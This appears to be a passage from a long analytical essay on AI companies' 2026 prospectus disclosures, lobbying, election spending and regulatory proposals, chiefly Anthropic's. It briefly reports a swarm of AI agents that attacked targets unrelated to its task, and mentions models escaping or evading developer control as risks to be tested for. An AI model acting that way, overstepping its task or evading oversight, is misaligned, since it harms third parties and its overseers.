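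The purpose of a prospectus also affects its tone. Ortutay quotes a passage on models that develop faster than Anthropic can make them safe. The passage lists the consequences as safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to the company's reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". Investors need to know about losses to the business, so the prospectus presents harm to everybody else mainly as a cause of those losses.

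### What the law rewards

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement about something important or misleads them by omitting a fact. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the officers who sign the registration statement and the banks that sell the shares are also liable, unless they can show that they took reasonable care to check it. A company therefore risks paying much more for a false promise in a registration statement than for one in an essay.

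The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. It shields a company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company gave meaningful warnings alongside it, or if investors cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not have used this defence if it had promised in its prospectus to compress a century of biology into ten years.

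Companies take less legal risk when they offer investors an opinion than when they make a promise. In the 2015 Omnicare case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes Amodei's most hopeful line to investors, which comes from a promotional video. "I think if we do this right", he said, "we can create an age of miracles". This would be very hard to sue over because it is phrased as an opinion, depends on a condition and gives no date. He also said in the video that the company must manage the technology's risks carefully.

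Warning investors about even a remote risk, on the other hand, does a company little harm, because investors expect long lists of risks. The SEC requires companies to describe their main risks, and a company that leaves out a risk may lose a lawsuit over it. Courts can also dismiss a complaint about a forecast if the company printed a specific warning beside it. This court-made protection, known as the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, covers initial public offerings as well.

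For this reason, the sentence about existential risk is only weak evidence of what Anthropic's directors believe. Their chief executive had publicly put the odds at 10 to 25 percent, so their lawyers would hardly have let them leave it out. The sentence was so predictable that Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried to draft a version in September, more than six weeks before the filing.

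The State of AI argues that Anthropic risked very little by talking about extinction until its officers and directors had to sign a document about it. This is half right, because signing made it risky to understate the dangers, but overstating them still carries almost no penalty. The risk factors are therefore also written out of self-interest, by people who gain from naming every possible harm. Treating them as the company's true opinion because the law required them is a mistake similar to taking the essays at face value.

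The specific facts deserve more trust. Courts can treat a company's statement as misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on that ground. So Anthropic had good reason to disclose the four break-ins and describe them accurately. Its assurance about the models' goals is less informative, because a company can truthfully say it found no evidence even if it didn't look very hard.

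### Self-improving AI for three audiences

The idea of AI that does the research needed to build better AI appears in the public essays, a policy paper and the prospectus, so comparing them is a good way to see how a message changes with its audience. In 2025 Altman told the public that AI was already speeding up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He wrote that progress would obviously be very different if AI could do a decade's research in a year or a month. He presented this mainly as good news.

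Anthropic gave policymakers a more worried account. On 4 June 2026, three days after the company's confidential filing, its Anthropic Institute published the paper "When AI Builds Itself". By then, the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into Anthropic's software, and a typical engineer there was producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article that compares the paper with the draft prospectus, quotes the paper's recommendation that the world keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

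For investors, self-improving AI became a business necessity. In Mowshowitz's reading, it is the core of Anthropic's plan, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will not carry out most of "Pacing the Frontier", its proposals on the speed of AI development, unless the whole industry does. (It will admit outside evaluators on its own.)

The paper and the plan are compatible, since a company may want everyone to slow down and still race while the others do. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly made its suggestion of a slowdown conditional on agreement from other developers around the world and some means of enforcement. Even so, an official who read only the policy paper might not have realised how much of the company's business depended on the process it was offering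 to pause.

### What Anthropic has staked

Anthropic's contracts are better evidence of what it expects than the language it uses to describe the future. It has committed to spend about $750 billion on computing, according to Mills, or roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so $750 billion is about eleven years of revenue at that rate. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their use quickly. If Anthropic failed to meet certain obligations, its other creditors might be able to demand early repayment.

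These commitments are strong evidence that Anthropic believes its commercial forecast, because they will pay off if demand for AI keeps growing very fast but could ruin the company if it does not. General Electric also believed in its reactor prices, though, and lost a fortune on them. Shareholders who bought in November will bear part of the loss if Anthropic is wrong.

Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. General Electric and Westinghouse held back their nuclear reactors until Congress limited their liability, but Anthropic kept selling its AI. It may think a catastrophe is less likely than its warnings suggest. It also had less freedom to wait, because AI is its whole business, while nuclear power was a small part of the other two companies' business.

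### The share sales

SpaceX, which owns the developer of the chatbot Grok, went public in June 2026. Risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing. The AI risks included lesser ones, such as that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes might produce explicit images and misinformation. According to Semafor, OpenAI had lawyers at Cooley and Wachtell working on its own public offering by September.

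Demand was high enough for Anthropic to charge $83 a share in its IPO, above the $70 to $78 it had planned, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion, more than SpaceX's $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at just over $97, up 17 percent (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

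Investors could have believed the warning about humanity and still paid the high price. If AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would the cash or government bonds that the investors could have held instead. The risk of extinction therefore gives a buyer almost no reason to pay less. Smaller disasters ought to affect the price much more, because there would still be courts and regulators afterward.

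Now that Anthropic is listed, the safe harbour protects most of the forecasts it gives investors, as it has long protected those of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic's future reports could easily be more optimistic than its prospectus even if the company's beliefs have not changed.

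## What AI companies have asked governments to do

When a company asks for a law, it has to specify what the law should require and who should obey it, so its requests are less vague than its forecasts. Readers can compare the two. The large American AI companies broadly agree that they need more data centres and electricity. They disagree about how far the government should regulate them, and several have changed their positions.

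### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability, and could withdraw a licence from a developer that broke its safety standards. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading for regulation before. (AT&T had come close, under Theodore Vail.)

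OpenAI told European officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", according to documents that Time magazine published in June 2023. The high-risk category carried the heaviest duties in the EU's planned AI Act. OpenAI's approach would have placed those duties mainly on businesses that used the model for something risky, such as screening job applicants. The text that the European Parliament approved that month left out the wording OpenAI disliked, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for similar changes.

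The two requests are compatible, because Altman wanted licences for powerful models, most of which did not exist yet. But together they would have left the products OpenAI was then selling lightly regulated. Altman later abandoned the idea of licences, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be disastrous to make developers get government approval before releasing a model.

### California's two bills

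California's SB 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill in 2024, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, supported it.

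In July 2024, Anthropic asked for amendments to California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, including the removal of a provision that would have let the state sue over poor safety plans before any harm had happened. After the legislature made some of these changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, was much milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but this is only modest evidence that it would accept strict rules, since it and its main competitors were already publishing such frameworks. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements.

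### China as a reason

In early 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, and companies used competition with China to support different requests. OpenAI asked for federal protection from state AI laws and the freedom to train models on copyrighted work. It warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such material and American ones could not. Google also asked for federal law to override state AI laws and for copyright exceptions, but it complained that export controls on chips could burden American cloud companies. Anthropic asked for tighter export controls, government testing of models for security risks, and 50 gigawatts of new electricity supply for AI by 2027.

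Each company asked for the measure that suited its own business and presented it as the way to stay ahead of China. A request can be sensible even if the company making it would profit. China is a serious competitor, but that doesn't settle whether export controls should be tighter or looser.

### Federal law against state law

AI companies have most persistently asked for pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A company that operates in fifty states has a fair reason to want one set of rules, but Congress could override the state laws without putting much in their place. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to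 challenge state AI laws in court.

OpenAI returned to the subject in June 2026 with a federal framework that also proposed a stronger government centre for testing models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the framework for presenting a sequence of steps as a list of obligations and not spelling out the earlier steps. It finds the part on overriding state law much more developed than the part on measuring risk. If Congress adopted the framework as written, states would lose their powers before the federal government knew how to use its own.

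New York and Illinois have meanwhile passed more laws that a federal law might override. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softened version in December 2025, but still asked for a federal law. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

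A company's official position does not always match its leaders' political donations. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a political network that then spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Although the donation was their own money and not OpenAI's, a legislator considering a similar law would probably pay more attention to the $8 million than to the company's official position.

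### Amodei's proposal to slow down

By 2026 Anthropic was asking for much more regulation than its competitors. In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the company also proposed wage insurance and a larger social safety net for people whose work AI disrupts. Those proposals fit Anthropic's vision, because a company that expects AI to transform the economy should also expect many people to need help.

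Under Anthropic's June framework, as described by The Decoder, developers of the most capable models would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

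In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to its task. He thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

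Amodei's plan has three steps:

- Embedded evaluators: outside experts, such as those of the testing group METR, get roughly the access of an employee and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying them.

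Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The agreement among companies needs government help, because competitors that jointly limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that AI companies were raising antitrust as an issue in Washington.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Their approval committed them to very little, since the limits on pace would bind no company until the others agreed. The idea has nonetheless spread. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of autumn 2026 advocated similar evaluators across the industry. By December, Mowshowitz (2026) was reporting in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wanted to pace development.

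### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei means what he writes but objects to the arrangement Amodei proposes. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, and he argues that oversight without that threat amounts to self-regulation.

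Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth of what the employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, while matching those salaries would make evaluators dependent on funders with a stake in it. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

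The question about pay is fair, and it would remain even if the law required evaluators. Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because the September essay called on governments to require the evaluators at every frontier company. But no government had done so, and without a legal requirement Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked. Karpf predicted that Anthropic would revise its proposals if they got in its way.

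### The leaked bill

A month later Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

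The draft let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. This would not have answered Karpf's objection, because an accountant's fee for an audit does not normally depend on the results either. Arthur Andersen had a conflict of interest because it wanted to keep Enron as a client. The assignment system in Anthropic's June framework would deal with this better, since a company that cannot choose its evaluator is less able to reward a lenient one with more work.

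Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill infuriated AI safety campaigners. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic told its critics it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

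Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the ideas in the September essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this defence, arguing that a draft from the company most associated with safety sets a starting point for negotiations. Amodei has since said that he had not read the text and that his team went beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

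Cimino's account is plausible, but Mowshowitz is right about how bargaining works. A lobbyist's draft shows roughly what a company would settle for, while an essay by its chief executive presents what he would like people to think it wants. The two differed greatly in October 2026, perhaps because of Anthropic's commercial interests or its staff's guess about what a Republican Congress would pass.

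### The November principles

On 30 November, with Democrats due to take control of Congress in January, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They cover risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself without human involvement, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry.

Several of Amodei's proposals are stronger than the leaked draft. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wants the government to be able to block a model that poses "an unacceptable risk to the public", even if the company would only use it internally. He also conceded Karpf's main point, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should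 mainly set a minimum, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

Amodei also answered the argument that regulation would let China catch up. He proposed combining regulation with controls on chip exports, a block on Chinese access to data centres abroad, and better protection of American companies' models. OpenAI and Google had cited China in 2025 to argue for fewer rules at home, while Amodei cites it to argue for more rules on exports, which Anthropic already supported.

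Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using that model to help improve future ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. The two-month delay is a real sacrifice in this industry if the model would otherwise have been ready sooner, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than another essay, but it shows little about whether Anthropic would accept a binding limit that it could not lift itself.

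*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have so far been poorly received outside the company. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any regulation Congress passed.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Federal law requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying. The older technology companies still spend the most, but the frontier AI companies are catching up. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in previous years. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. These figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta spent $5.9 million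 in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year before. Its percentages imply that they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. That figure is hard to reconcile with *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026), which gives $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together and reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. The Project probably counts some payments that Stan leaves out. Spending is rising quickly by either count.

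These sums are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was more than two thousand times what all three companies spent on lobbying. The totals also don't show what the lobbyists asked for. Anthropic, which publicly supported stricter rules, spent more than OpenAI in the first half of the year.

### The 2026 midterm elections

AI companies and their investors also funded two networks of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the Brockmans and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million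 and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be used on elections. That condition may have limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigns.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). All outside groups together spent $3.69 billion on congressional races, according to *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026), so the AI groups accounted for about 2 percent. The table shows some of the races they spent on, using Sataua's figures.

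| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
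| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,426 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

In the most expensive fight, the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much as its opponents and lost. This counts against the claim by the campaigner Brendan Steinhauser, who told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation either. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the spending had helped draw attention to AI as an issue.

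After the primaries the networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. The results are not good evidence of whether the money worked, because the candidates in safe seats would have won anyway, and many Republicans without AI companies' support also lost as Democrats won both houses of Congress. In South Carolina, though, the money may have hurt Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

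Super PACs can also influence politicians without changing who wins. Leading the Future copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, which raised a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. A legislator who has seen $8 million spent in someone else's primary may drop a bill before any money is spent on the next race. Election results cannot measure this effect. Altman, however, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

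The public record of the money is also incomplete. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### Evidence that companies changed policy

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. It compares them with the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries and claims that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The donations are well documented, but testing the claim requires comparing what officials did with what they would have done without the money. President Trump's administration already favoured light regulation, so when a favourable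 decision followed a donation, the donor could have been rewarding officials for a view they already shared.

Academic research on AI has the same difficulty. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies help decide which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews can help identify where to look for influence, but they cannot show how often it works, because the experts were giving their opinions and saw the same public events as everyone else.

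Karam Kang's 2016 study of American energy legislation comes closer to measuring an effect. Kang estimated that lobbying only very slightly changed a bill's chance of passing, but that companies still earned more than 130 percent on what they spent because so much money depended on the result. If AI lobbying is similar, AI companies' small budgets could be excellent investments even though most of their requests fail. But the estimate depends on a model of how companies decide what to spend, and energy companies have been lobbying Congress for much longer than AI companies have.

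The best evidence that companies' requests changed legislation concerns individual clauses. Anthropic requested changes to California's SB 1047 in a public letter, the changes appeared in the bill within weeks, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, acknowledged that several of them came from Anthropic. The company therefore changed the text, but the bill did not become law because Governor Newsom vetoed it, persuaded by other people or by his own doubts.

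### AT&T, General Motors and the reactor makers

Altman's request for licences and Anthropic's for supervision resemble Vail's request for regulation by public commissions. Altman, Amodei and Vail all led large companies whose competitors were trying to catch up, and Vail used regulation to escape competition. Amodei likewise writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without costing them their commercial advantage. But Vail wanted a monopoly, while Amodei's limits would also apply to Anthropic and might let slower companies catch up. Anthropic's June framework also exempts developers whose models are not capable enough to be very dangerous. AT&T's conditions for connecting other companies' lines had excluded most calls, so the conditions in Anthropic's next draft, such as how many people must be in danger before the government can act, may be a better test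 of its intentions.

The campaign to override state laws is closer to what the electricity companies wanted, because in both cases the companies preferred the level of government likely to demand less of them. Electricity holding companies had largely escaped state control, and they fought federal regulation. States can regulate AI companies, so many of those companies would rather deal with the federal government.

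The reactor manufacturers refused to sell without a limit on their liability. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in November that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The closest parallel to the manufacturers' demand is OpenAI and Google's request for freedom to train on copyrighted work, which would also remove a potentially expensive legal risk. But the companies did not wait for an answer before training their models, so they had less bargaining power than General Electric and Westinghouse.

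Of AI companies' requests to governments, those for electricity, permits and data centres are the most like General Motors' campaign for highways. The companies can build models but cannot easily supply a whole region with power. But the politics are very different. Congress accepted the idea of the Interstates, while in November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

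## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that give them

General Electric discussed the worst possible reactor accident with Congress when it wanted protection from the cost of one, but promoted atomic energy to everyone else. AI companies warn the general public that their product could be disastrous, and many critics see these warnings as another kind of promotion.

Few large companies warn of catastrophe from AI. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of public statements by the world's 1,000 largest companies, estimates that 62 percent acknowledge no AI risks. Among the largest 100, 32 percent acknowledge none. Those that do mention risks mostly name discrimination, fraud, and weapons and cyberattacks. This suggests that frightening people is not an easy way to make money from AI, though many of these companies buy AI rather than develop it.

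The argument about the companies' motives became heated in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) describes how quickly the companies' leaders joined in. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and four days later called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the call. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and many people concluded that the warnings served its commercial interests.

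### Danger as an advertisement

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). A critic who warns that an app will soon control every teenager's mind accepts the seller's claim about how powerful the app is and disagrees only about whether that power is good. Journalists do this too, and Vice admitted that its own technology desk was often fond of it.

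The technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI bring AI companies press coverage and impress investors. *Jacobin* adds that a machine able to destroy everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment.

If warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that give them, investors should like the warnings, and companies should emphasise them most when addressing buyers. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked several people in finance about the investors' side. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought existential risk, if anything, helped the companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. An analyst at the rating agency S&P said that the end of civilisation didn't come up in meetings. The investor Paul Kedrosky said some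 people feared the talk could backfire by leading the White House to take a share of the company.

These few opinions conflict, and share prices don't settle the question. AI stocks fell during the September warnings, but stocks fall for many reasons. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) points out that investors bought Anthropic's shares in November despite the warning. This shows that the warning didn't deter them, but it doesn't show that the warning attracted them, since Anthropic's revenue was growing fast enough to do that.

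The companies' choice of audience does not fit the advertising explanation well. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the name So8res (2026), Nate Soares, who thinks the danger is real and Anthropic's conduct inadequate, describes a television interview from September. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject to what Coxon had meant, and the closest he came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If he had been using the danger as advertising, he would have said yes. Anthropic's prospectus, which investors were certain to read, was also milder than what its staff say elsewhere.

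Warnings can also lose a company business. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which was unusually good at cyberattacks. This may have given Anthropic some mystique, but OpenAI got the customers when it then released a model that David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, considered about as capable. According to *Leviathan Waking*, Sacks applauded OpenAI for making its model broadly available and said it might be the first of its kind "that defenders actually get to use".

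### Distant danger and present harm

Others think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls such talk "highly convenient" for the companies, whatever their leaders believe. She finds the timing of the September warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the warnings present executives as humanity's "reluctant guardians", while the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm tracks is overlooked. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of corporate surveillance, similarly think the warnings distract people from the companies' growing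 economic power.

If warnings of catastrophe serve companies by distracting people from present harm, attention to that harm should fall when the warnings increase. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) split this distraction argument into claims that could be checked: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

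Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the claims that warnings of catastrophe attract investment or distract from AI's present harms. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed laws against deepfakes in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The researchers conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they concede that there could be some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so they are not disinterested, but the laws Newsom signed are on the public record.

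O'Sullivan reads Biden's order differently. He agrees that it mentions civil rights and labour, but points out that its strongest obligations applied to developers of very large models. Both descriptions are accurate. O'Sullivan's point is the better argument that warnings of catastrophe distract from other harms, because a government can mention many issues but put most of its effort into one. To prove it, though, he would have to show that warehouse workers would have got stronger protection if nobody had mentioned superintelligence, and American workers lacked that protection long before ChatGPT.

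Lennard's own example has since turned out badly for her. Two months after the warnings that were supposed to distract Americans from data centres, voters rejected nearly all the data centres on their ballots. (Researchers have also tested distraction in experiments.)

### Fear as a barrier to competitors

The most popular cynical explanation for these warnings is regulatory capture. If AI is terribly dangerous, the argument goes, perhaps only a few large, well-connected companies should be allowed to build it. The theory predicts that frightened officials will adopt rules that the companies giving the warnings can meet and their rivals cannot. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes this theory in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* in order to reject it.

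So far the federal government has not done this. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release and stated that nothing in it authorised a compulsory licence. A paper for the Hoover Institution reports that he had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because, he said, he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. Officials instead put informal pressure on the companies that had been giving the warnings. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both ended up getting the government's approval before widely releasing their latest models. They had to deal with threats of export controls and with agencies that sometimes disagreed with one another.

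A company may have hoped to profit from fear even if it failed to, so this doesn't rule out the motive. But it suggests that such a company would have little control over what frightened officials did next.

Some people who promote the capture theory have interests of their own. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups spread much of the September talk about a safety plot because they want AI left unregulated. Investors who fund campaigns for light regulation would like voters to think that regulation is a trick by Anthropic. Even if Johnston is right, the capture theory could still be true, just as Anthropic's warnings could be true despite its share sale.

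### Alexander's reply

Alexander thinks that all three explanations are clearly wrong, and he makes three arguments.

Researchers with nothing to sell are also worried about catastrophe. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest award for their work on deep learning, now campaign about the risks of AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the award and runs a $3 billion AI company, isn't worried.

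The survey is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It doesn't establish Alexander's further claim that company staff are no more likely than outsiders to warn of catastrophe, since that would require asking both groups the same question. He also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and left so that he could speak freely.

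Second, some leaders were worried before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not then work in technology, debated the risks of superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first campaigners on the subject. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped developers could cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to OpenAI's executives. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, the company's president, could not see how this would help and kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

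If Hedley remembers the meeting correctly, the executive who cared most about winning saw no commercial use for the warnings, which counts against the idea that they began as marketing. The evidence about Amodei is also better than most evidence about motives, because a record from 2013 cannot have been written to help a share sale in 2026, but it concerns only one man. Jacobin notes that the danger was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, so there the fear and the business began together.

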